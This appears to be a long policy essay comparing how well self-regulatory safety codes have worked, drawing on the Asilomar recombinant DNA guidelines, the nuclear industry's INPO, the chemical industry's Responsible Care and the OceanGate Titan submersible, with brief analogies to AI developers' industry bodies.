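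There was also a theoretical reason to doubt the worst fears. Bacteria carrying genes they don't need usually grow more slowly than their natural relatives. NIH calculated that if an engineered strain made up 90 percent of a population but grew 10 percent more slowly, it would shrink to one cell in a million after a little over 200 generations, or about nine days at one generation an hour. But the argument fails when the new gene helps the bacterium, as antibiotic resistance may. NIH also conceded that its confidence in the Guidelines "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists." Many of those scientists wanted to do the experiments, although they were probably right about K-12.

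The Guidelines also weakened the case for a statute, because they already covered federally funded research and most companies said they would comply voluntarily. As a result, the Guidelines came close to replacing a statute by default.

### Cambridge makes the guidelines law

Cambridge, Massachusetts, did legislate. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory there, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of it from a newspaper article. He asked why the university wanted to do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. That summer the city council halted recombinant DNA work at P3 and above for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor.

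Scheffler (2025) describes what happened next in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history written for the conference's 50th anniversary. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research continue with extra precautions, such as monitoring the health of laboratory staff. The council then passed an ordinance that banned P4 work and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own committees. The ordinance also incorporated the NIH Guidelines by reference, requiring all other work to conform strictly to them. Baltimore, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the city now forbade experiments that NIH allowed.

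The ordinance mattered more as companies took up the technique, because NIH's control over grants did not apply to them. According to Scheffler, commercial uses soon made up at least 95 percent of recombinant DNA work. Some companies tried to avoid local rules. Cetus, based in Berkeley, California, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighboring Emeryville. When Emeryville also passed rules, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them.

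Biogen was the first commercial biotechnology firm to choose Cambridge. Its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers preferred a city that had already been through the political dispute over neighboring ones that might still ban the work. When Biogen applied in 1980, it emerged that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the city's rules. Biogen helped the city rewrite them. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but insisted that the city not reconsider its permit every year. The council passed the new ordinance in 1981 by eight votes to one.

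Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried to locate in Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting on the plan, and the city would not issue a permit. The firm eventually moved to Cambridge. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had regulations on recombinant DNA, and the industry's trade association was promoting a model ordinance based on the one in Cambridge. Banks that lent money for laboratories asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a borrower had gone through the city's approval process.

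Scheffler concludes that predictable local rules helped the industry grow. The companies' documents support this for Boston, where firms had a strong reason to stay near two universities. Firms without such a reason could more easily go elsewhere, and Scheffler acknowledges that other regions probably developed differently.

### The safety record and unreported harm

Half a century of recombinant DNA work has produced no known epidemic. This strongly suggests that the worst fears of 1974 were exaggerated, at least for the weakened laboratory strains that most researchers used. It is weaker evidence of how well the Guidelines worked, because harmless experiments would have produced the same record without any rules.

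The record also lacks a reliable count of experiments. From January 1980, many scientists who used K-12 no longer had to send NIH the details of their work and needed only to notify their local committee. Without a total, nobody can apply the rule of three to the clean record. Escapes did occur. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. The company said the organism was not dangerous, and its president took water samples from nearby sewers.

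Gene therapy trials later showed much more clearly how complete the reporting was. Doctors in these trials gave patients recombinant DNA, and the Guidelines required them to report serious adverse events to NIH immediately. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died in September 1999 after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a gene carried by an altered cold virus. NIH then asked for the records of other trials that used the same type of virus. Investigators disclosed 691 serious adverse events, of which they had reported only 39 (about 6 percent) in the way the Guidelines required.

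The 652 late reports show that researchers can neglect a reporting duty on a large scale even when their funding depends on it, and NIH found the gap only because a death led it to ask. The total is not a count of injuries from gene therapy, because an adverse event is any harm that occurs during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it, and many patients in these trials were already very ill.

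Before Gelsinger died, NIH had proposed abolishing the committee that wrote the Guidelines (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996), though it later kept the committee in a reduced role. After his death, NIH revised the reporting rules. One amendment let investigators delegate the reporting if they filed a letter naming the person responsible (NIH, 2002).

### Two readings of Asilomar

Admirers see Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern hazardous experiments. Researchers noticed a risk before anyone was known to have been hurt, stopped some of their own work and accepted rules stricter than those they had proposed. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) compare the conference, which individual scientists organized, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. They consider both to have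 had profound consequences. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, add that a European scientists' organization helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

The restraint was easier because the new techniques had no practical application yet, a fact the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* acknowledged. Scientists who paused lost time and perhaps priority over rivals, but no company lost sales.

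Critics say the scientists kept control by narrowing the question. Scheffler notes that the conference discussed the conditions under which the research should proceed, not whether it should. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the participants that the public had to share in the decision. In 1976 its MIT chapter surveyed 150 technicians, students and others, who were closer to the hazard than most of the professors who wrote the rules. The chapter raised problems such as poor safety training and the lack of clean places to eat.

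*Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on AI-generated research, makes the criticism more sharply, arguing that molecular biologists dominated the conference to protect their freedom to do research and abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade as competition grew. Johnson gives another reason for the retreat, that experience had convinced many people the early risk estimates were too high. Both explanations could be true, but the second does not show that outsiders would have agreed to each loosening of the restrictions.

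Cambridge's board of residents let the research go ahead under rules only moderately stricter than NIH's, so fears that a lay board would simply stop the work proved wrong there. But Somerville's residents were much less willing to allow the research, and a scientist who wanted to start experiments quickly had reason to prefer Asilomar's approach.

### Where statute took over

Congress passed laws on dangerous pathogens only after concern shifted from accidents to deliberate attacks. In 1995 an American with no legitimate need for plague bacteria bought some by mail. A 1996 law required the government to control shipments of the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, a second law extended the controls to anyone who possessed such agents. Laboratories must register, people with access must pass a federal background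 check, and government inspectors can visit. Unregistered possession can lead to prison. These rules apply to companies and universities, regardless of who funds the work.

The select-agent regulations require prior federal approval for certain experiments, including giving an agent resistance to a drug used to control it. The wording on drug resistance closely follows one of the prohibitions in the 1976 Guidelines. In this case a peer-developed rule shaped the law, which added the inspectors and penalties the rule had lacked.

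Select-agent law works from a list, so it can miss an experiment that makes an unlisted microbe more dangerous. Research that gives a microbe new or stronger abilities is called gain-of-function research, and the government has mostly overseen it through funding, as it did with recombinant DNA. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that a policy written in 2024 was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The office missed the deadline, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that September.

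The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, and was publicly released on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread or evade vaccines, if serious harm to society could follow. Where that result is possible but not clearly expected, an independent body must review the project before an agency can fund it. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such experiments, largely welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He particularly praised the separate review of borderline cases, since no list could cover them all in advance.

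Much of the new policy's procedure resembles that of 1976. The researcher makes the first judgment of the hazard, and a local committee of at least five experts helps assess it. But the new policy subjects the researcher's judgment to stricter checks. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. Anyone who discovers mid-project that their work may be dangerous must stop and report this within 24 hours. For violations, an institution can lose its current federal funding and be barred from life-sciences grants for up to five years.

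The policy was not yet fully in operation in early October 2026. The independent body was due by October 18, and institutions had until January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension remains in place until agencies issue their own guidance and the reviews are running.

The old gap in coverage of privately funded research also remains. An institution that takes federal life-sciences money must report dangerous privately funded experiments once a year, but the policy does not ban them. An institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, although refusing may hurt its chances of federal funding later. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping such research at every American organization would require further legislation.

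## Nuclear power and chemicals: industry codes with strong and weak enforcement

NIH could enforce its Guidelines only by withholding grants, so it had no power over companies that paid for their own research, such as those in the American nuclear power and chemical industries. Both industries wrote safety codes after disasters turned the public against them. Nuclear companies inspect and grade one another, and a government agency can close their plants, whereas chemical companies graded themselves for many years.

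### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. A presidential commission faulted both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its chapter *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes serious inadequacies in how the agency licensed and inspected plants. License applicants had to analyze accidents in which one system failed, but not accidents in which two failed independently, as happened at Three Mile Island.

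The investigators wanted strict government standards, and they also told the industry to set and police its own. The utilities responded in December 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes INPO as a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. Many of INPO's leaders have come from the Navy, which ran reactors before the utilities did. NRC's *Special Plenary Session Transcript* (2026) lists an admiral, Bob Willard, as INPO's current president.

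INPO writes standards for matters such as operator training, maintenance and management. These standards describe what the best plants do, whereas the NRC's rules set the minimum for keeping a license. INPO sends a team to each plant to watch people work and compare what they do with the standards. At the time of the oil spill, it inspected the country's 104 reactors every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Many of the inspectors work at other nuclear plants, so they know where to look for problems, and they take ideas back to their own plants.

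After the visit, INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It shows the grades to the chief executives at a closed meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who have seen its grade. The insurer that the utilities jointly own also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Jack Devanney, a blogger who thinks far more of INPO than of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance at all. If he is right, expelling a plant from INPO would come close to shutting it down.

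INPO does not publish its reports or grades. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out how its peers rate it.

The chief executives have a strong reason to care about one another's plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry stopped expanding for more than three decades, although only one company was involved. Federal law also requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance on the plant where it happened. This shared risk explains the title of the first detailed study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

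Rees interviewed well over a hundred people and credits INPO with transforming an industry whose earlier safety practices he found appalling. He calls its method communitarian regulation, in which members of a small community come to share standards and press one another to meet them. But he does not claim that peer pressure worked alone. In later work he described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet," which INPO could call on when a company ignored its peers.

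### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO's dealings with Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, show both the strength and the limits of peer pressure. INPO's inspectors criticized the plant's management for years in the 1980s, but the owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, changed little. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

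The company drew up a recovery plan, which INPO considered inadequate. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that its senior management was the problem. The company's president and chairman both left soon afterward, and the NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

INPO succeeded at Peach Bottom in identifying the real problem and helping to remove the people responsible. A government agency would have found it harder to tell a private company that its chief executive should leave. But INPO had known about the bad management for years without being able to end it, and the company had a pressing reason to listen only after the NRC closed the plant.

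INPO can also report a plant to the NRC. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. So few disclosures in some twenty years may mean that the threat of disclosure was usually enough, or that INPO was reluctant to report its own members.

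At Davis-Besse, in Ohio, neither INPO nor the NRC saw the danger in time. Water containing boric acid leaked through cracks in the tubes that enter the top of the reactor vessel, and over several years the acid ate a hole through more than six inches of steel. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressurized water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

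INPO's teams had visited Davis-Besse while the steel was corroding, and the NRC had inspectors stationed there. In 2001, after other plants found similar cracks, the NRC asked operators to check for them by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency's desire to save FirstEnergy money had strongly influenced the decision.

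Peer inspectors and government inspectors may thus fail together, especially if both rely on what the company tells them. FirstEnergy later paid $28 million to resolve a criminal case over false statements its employees had made to the NRC about past inspections. INPO has no comparable power over a company that lies to it.

Both organizations tried to correct themselves afterward. The record of a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing reprints INPO's principles for a strong safety culture. It also includes a report in which Congress's auditors urged the NRC to deal more aggressively with the problems Davis-Besse had exposed.

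### Who deserves credit for nuclear safety?

American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO's founding. In 1980 problems caused the average reactor to shut down automatically about seven times, but by the end of the 1990s this happened less than once a year. In 1980 plants produced less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and in 2025 they produced 92.7 percent (Neill, 2026, in *Nuclear Energy*).

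These are indirect measures of safety. A well-maintained plant breaks down less often, so high output can be a good sign. But an owner can also raise output by postponing a shutdown for inspection, as FirstEnergy did.

The event that matters most is another melted core, and there has been none in the United States since 1979. By a rough count, American reactors have since operated for about 4,500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Applying the rule of three, the highest risk still compatible with this record, at 95 percent confidence, is

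3 ÷ 4,500 = about 1 meltdown in 1,500 reactor-years.

With 94 reactors now in service, that would mean a meltdown every 16 years on average. The true risk may well be far lower, but the absence of meltdowns alone cannot prove it.

INPO's contribution to the improvement is harder still to determine. The NRC tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, just as INPO began its inspections. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Later changes in the electricity market also gave owners a stronger financial reason to keep their plants running reliably.

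Writers on nuclear power therefore tend to credit whichever body they prefer. Devanney dismisses the NRC's inspectors as paper pushers and praises INPO's as experienced operators. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group often critical of the industry, credits the NRC with restoring a healthy safety culture at several troubled plants, though it thinks the agency's own culture is just as bad. The Peach Bottom case suggests that the NRC and INPO depended on each other, as Rees also thought. If so, nobody knows how INPO would perform without the NRC, because the two have always operated together.

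### Responsible Care

In December 1984 poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety program called Responsible Care the following year. The American industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later renamed the American Chemistry Council), adopted the program in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

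King and Lenox describe a chemical industry worried about its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careless firm's accident hurt careful firms too.

The American program had ten principles and six codes. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products and relations with neighbors. They listed more than a hundred management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

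Every member of the association had to join the program, but each assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report, signed by its chief executive, that nobody outside the company had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another through an association. That limit also matters for the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI developers.

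The program's supporters expected informal pressure to be enough, with executives from leading companies embarrassing the laggards at meetings, members sharing methods, and managers gradually coming to accept higher standards as their own. Its critics expected poor performers to join for the reputation and then do little. The chemical industry is an unusually good place to test these predictions because many companies stayed outside the association and the law requires factories to report their toxic emissions.

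### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox began with the federal Toxic Release Inventory, which lists how many pounds of each chemical a factory releases in a year. As some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, they weighted each by its toxicity before adding them up:

E = Σ (*w* × *e*)

Here *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical released, and *w* is 1 divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the government. That minimum is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

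Next they estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that level. They combined the scores of each company's factories and tested whether members of Responsible Care improved faster from year to year than other companies.

The study found that larger, better-known and dirtier companies were more likely to be members. After joining, these companies improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies typically differed by about 0.8 points. Over six years, it would add up to about a third of that typical difference.

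The companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture, so this result does not prove that the program made members worse. King and Lenox therefore compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison depends on the few companies whose membership changed after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement.

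The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in the period studied. After the program began, non-members increased their annual rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have directed public pressure toward companies that had not joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They looked for circumstances that would make a company more likely to be a member but would not directly change pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose, for example, that New Jersey officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it must make some of the improvements anyway, and once it joins, its Louisiana plant is in the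 program too. If pollution at the Louisiana plant then changes, the program is a more likely cause than the pressure from New Jersey officials.

This method, called instrumental variables, fails if Dow copies the New Jersey improvements in Louisiana for reasons unrelated to the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for such problems. They also used a second set of circumstances, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

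They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would offset nearly four years of that decline. An earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee. It found increases of 7 to 9 percent in some calculations and no clear change in others. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the program reduced the average member's pollution.

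### Accidents and outside certification

The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. The study counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital, according to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

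Companies' own interests could explain why the program reduced accidents but not pollution. An explosion can kill employees and destroy equipment, so a company gains from learning how to prevent one, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Ayres and Braithwaite think voluntary programs mainly stop violations that cost the company money, so they would expect such a program to work better against accidents. The data cannot confirm this explanation, but it would reconcile the two studies' results.

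By October 2002 the association had replaced the six codes with a management system, as Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported, and from 2005 it made members have outside auditors certify their compliance. Andrew King credits his research with Lenox with a direct role in the program's reform, citing a federal report, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

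Two studies found no measurable benefit from certification, although it seemed to supply what the program had lacked. Both compared changes at members' plants before and after 2005 with changes at other plants over the same period. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined the frequency and severity of accidents.

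| Study | Plants and years | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Members improved emissions more slowly, or no differently |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership raised pollution by 15.9 percent |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership reduced accidents, by 69 percent in the main estimate |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification had no discernible effect on emissions |
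| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification had no significant effect on accidents |

Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare. But it is also plausible that certification did little. An auditor who certifies a management system checks that the company has procedures and follows them. The company still chooses its own targets, so it can pass without reducing its emissions. It also chooses and pays the auditor.

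### Promises and government inspection

Responsible Care's members still had to obey environmental law, and government inspectors visited some of their plants far more often than others. To learn whether such visits matter, Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked which of the facilities that had promised to regulate themselves improved their compliance.

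Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when government inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Both findings make sense if managers learn from frequent inspections that compliance matters, while companies that promise under threat mainly want the threat to go away. But regulators choose where to inspect, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of facilities they visit.

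Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. This is a serious weakness, since these facilities most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can supplement ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

### Why the nuclear code had more force

Both industries' associations could threaten to expel a member, but the threat was much more serious in nuclear power. A chemical company that left its association lost its seat at meetings and the use of the program's name, but could keep making and selling chemicals. A nuclear utility that lost INPO's approval could expect trouble with its insurer and close attention from the NRC.

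INPO's inspectors also observe the work directly, whereas Responsible Care relied on companies' own reports for roughly its first fifteen years. This difference affects peer pressure as well as formal penalties, because executives can hardly shame a colleague for poor performance they don't know about. But Davis-Besse and the certification studies show that outside inspection was not enough on its own.

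Chemical companies were also less exposed to one another's accidents. Bhopal damaged the whole industry's reputation, but other companies' plants kept running and people kept buying their products. The nuclear industry also has far fewer companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that 26 utilities owned the country's nuclear plants, on 66 sites, in 2011, while King and Lenox counted about 1,500 chemical companies. Rees adds that government regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, which made it easier for them to share what they knew.

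The Oil Spill Commission had to consider how to give an industry code this kind of force where companies do compete. One of its chairmen, William Reilly, was considering a body like INPO that might share its evaluations with insurers and government regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). In its final report, the commission insisted that such a body could only supplement public regulation.

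Electric utilities provide some of the best evidence for that view. Many run both nuclear plants and coal plants, which produce toxic ash. When political opposition blocked government rules for storing the ash, the utilities wrote a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam failed at a Tennessee Valley Authority coal plant in eastern Tennessee, releasing more than a billion gallons of ash. The Authority also runs nuclear reactors, which both INPO and the NRC inspect.

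## The Titan submersible: a code that one operator refused

The nuclear companies that belonged to INPO could put heavy pressure on an owner who ignored its standards. Builders and operators of private submersibles had no such power over one another. They had a detailed safety code, which the operators of the deepest-diving craft followed, but a company that refused to follow it could keep diving.

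### Classification and the limits of the law

The people in a submersible sit inside a pressure hull, which keeps the air at surface pressure. At the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 meters down, the water pressure is nearly 380 times the air pressure at sea level, and everyone aboard dies if the hull fails.

An owner who wants independent proof that a hull is strong enough can go to a classification society, a private organization such as DNV or the American Bureau of Shipping that writes standards for building and running ships. The society reviews the plans, witnesses the critical tests, surveys the finished vessel and issues a certificate, which stays valid only if the vessel passes further surveys. The owner chooses the society, much as chemical companies chose their auditors under Responsible Care, but the surveyors examine the hull itself as well as the paperwork. Classification societies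 don't operate submersibles, so their rules are a peer-developed code only in a loose sense. A committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) comes closer with the standard it has published since 1977 for pressure vessels that carry people.

American law relied heavily on this private system. Since December 1993, any submersible that carries even one paying passenger has needed a Coast Guard inspection. But the Coast Guard has no inspection standards designed for submersibles. It adapts its rules for surface boats using a nonbinding 1993 circular, which relies on classification societies to certify hulls. Research submersibles could avoid most of the rules if a local Coast Guard office designated them as oceanographic research vessels. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, issued guidelines for passenger submersibles in 2001,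 but they are voluntary unless a country adopts them into law.

Builders soon learned to stay out of the regulated category. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reports in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) that tourist craft made up 37 percent of the submersibles built from 1960 to 1993, but only 18 percent of those built from 1994 to 2017. Over the same periods, the share of small craft that fitted none of the usual categories rose from negligible to 68 percent. An industry representative told investigators that "the key was to just find an exception."

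The sector's safety record is hard to express as a rate. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) credits established deep-sea practice with a strong record, but its summary gives no figures. Excluding military and home-built craft, the Marine Technology Society, a professional association, counts 326 submersibles built worldwide since 1960, of which 161 were active in 2023. Calculating a rate would also require the number of dives. The last rescue from the deep sea was in 1973, which suggests that serious trouble is rare. But rescues are an incomplete measure too, because operators can free a trapped craft themselves and tell nobody, as OceanGate, the company that built Titan, had done.

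Apart from Titan, the society knew of nine submersibles able to reach 4,000 meters. Six followed a classification society's rules, three followed a navy's standard, and none carried paying passengers.

### OceanGate's hull and its case against classification

OceanGate, based in Everett, Washington, wanted to take customers to the Titanic. Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, chose a carbon-fiber cylinder with titanium ends glued on. Carbon fiber is lighter, so the craft could carry five people and would not need a specially built support ship.

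OceanGate's calculations greatly overestimated the hull's strength. For the first design, they predicted that the cylinder would collapse at about 13,200 meters, but a one-third scale model collapsed at about 4,200. For a later design, they predicted 7,500 meters, but one model collapsed at 2,800, and engineers stopped the test of another at 2,500 because it was about to fail. The company then changed the manufacturing process and built the full-size hull without testing a model made the new way.

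OceanGate had planned to have Titan classed but gave up the effort in 2018. It defended the decision the following February in a blog post, *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019). The post acknowledged that most major marine operators require the vessels they charter to be classed. But it objected that new designs often faced "a multi-year approval cycle," as the Washington Examiner quotes it, and that educating outsiders about every innovation before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation." It also argued that most accidents come from operators' mistakes and that classification does little to prevent them. According to a member of the industry who spoke to him, Rush said privately that classification was "too expensive" and "not doable."

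### The warnings of 2018

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had urged the company to let the American Bureau of Shipping inspect and certify the craft, according to Outside magazine. In January 2018 he inspected the first hull and reported serious concerns. Rush fired him within days. Lochridge then complained to OSHA under a law that protects seamen who report dangers, and told its investigator that pieces cut from the hull looked "like Swiss cheese." OceanGate sued him, partly for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, and he dropped his OSHA complaint. Neither the OSHA investigator nor the responsible Coast Guard officer could recall the two agencies discussing the case.

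The Houston Aquarium employee who complained about its diving was able to take the complaint to a local inspector's superiors. Lochridge had lost his job and was facing a lawsuit. The U.S. Coast Guard calls the lack of a timely OSHA investigation a missed opportunity, because early action might have led OceanGate to comply or to abandon its plans.

Two months later, members of the Marine Technology Society's submersible committee drafted a letter to Rush expressing "unanimous concern" about Titan and advising him to follow classification rules. Dozens of people in the industry signed it. They feared that OceanGate's experimental approach could lead to problems, or even catastrophe, with serious consequences for everyone in the business. Nuclear executives had the same reason to worry about one another's plants after Three Mile Island.

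The society's board decided that such a letter was outside its bylaws and never formally sent it, but Rush received a draft. He telephoned the committee's chairman to say he was leaving the association. The chairman replied that Rush couldn't leave because he had never paid to join. OceanGate did change its website afterward to describe Titan as experimental.

Philadelphia Electric had listened to INPO only after the NRC closed its plant. The submersible builders could not stop Rush from diving. They also could not cut off his customers or insurance by expelling him from their industry body, because he did not belong to it. AI developers that stay out of their industry's bodies present the same difficulty.

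### The failure of the second hull

OceanGate's first full-size hull cracked in 2019. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trip to the Titanic, and Rush fired him too. The second hull passed a test at the pressure found 4,200 meters down, then made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 meters, before it began carrying customers to the wreck in 2021.

On July 15, 2022, the people inside Titan heard a loud bang as it was returning from its 80th dive, by a count that included 49 dives by the scrapped first hull. Sensors recorded a sudden jump in the strain on the hull. OceanGate plotted the readings against time, which made dives hard to compare. When the NTSB later plotted them against depth, it saw that after the bang, the hull had behaved differently near the surface on every dive with complete data. It concluded that layers of carbon fiber had separated where the glue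 between them contained gaps.

Titan dived again four days after the bang. It then spent the winter outdoors in Newfoundland, where it froze and thawed repeatedly. On June 18, 2023, on its first dive toward the Titanic that year, it imploded at a depth of about 3,350 meters, killing Rush and the four others aboard.

By then the second hull had reached the Titanic 13 times. This record sounds reassuring, but the formula behind the rule of three shows how little it proved:

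(1 − *p*)¹³ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.21

Thirteen successful dives are compatible with a one in five chance of disaster on each dive. Even that figure is too generous, because it is based on a constant risk, and each dive may have weakened the hull further.

Rush's presence on board also complicates a common argument for peer-developed codes, that people who share a danger will take care to control it. Scientific divers did so through boards of their colleagues, whereas Rush could overrule everyone who understood the danger. His customers had much less information than he did. OceanGate sent them drafts of a liability waiver but did not discuss it in detail or collect signatures until they had paid and traveled to the port.

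### Did certification stand in the way?

OceanGate was right that the existing rules did not cover its hull. The American Bureau of Shipping had no classification requirements for carbon-fiber submersible hulls and knew of no industry standard for them. DNV, at least, had left this gap deliberately, though OceanGate took it for a failure to keep up. DNV had rules for fiber-reinforced plastics but had never applied them to a hull with people inside, because it considered carbon fiber unsuitable for heavy compression.

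There was also a procedure for unusual designs. An appendix to the ASME standard describes how a builder can prove a new material, with an independent body witnessing the tests:

- Three full-size hulls must survive six times the maximum working pressure.
- A model or full-size hull must survive 10,000 hours of continuous pressure, or shorter tests at two or three times the working pressure.
- A full-size hull must go repeatedly to working pressure and back, which determines how many dives the design may make.
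- The hull that will carry people must hold one and a half times the working pressure for an hour.

The rule for the third test is

approved dives = (test cycles ÷ 2) − 1,000

OceanGate wanted a hull that would last 10,000 dives, which would have required 22,000 test cycles. Approval for even 50 dives would have required 2,100. The first test, at six times the working pressure, would have been even harder. For a craft rated to 4,000 meters, that pressure corresponds to a depth of 24,000 meters, more than twice as deep as the deepest ocean trench. OceanGate calculated that its second hull would collapse at 7,500 meters.

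A small company could fairly call these demands prohibitive. The margins are large because nobody yet knows how an unfamiliar material will behave, and OceanGate's scale models had shown how wrong its predictions could be. The complaint about delay is weaker. OceanGate commissioned its first stress analysis in 2015 and first took customers to the Titanic in 2021. A multi-year approval might have fitted into those six years, and the company lost much of that time because its hulls and models failed.

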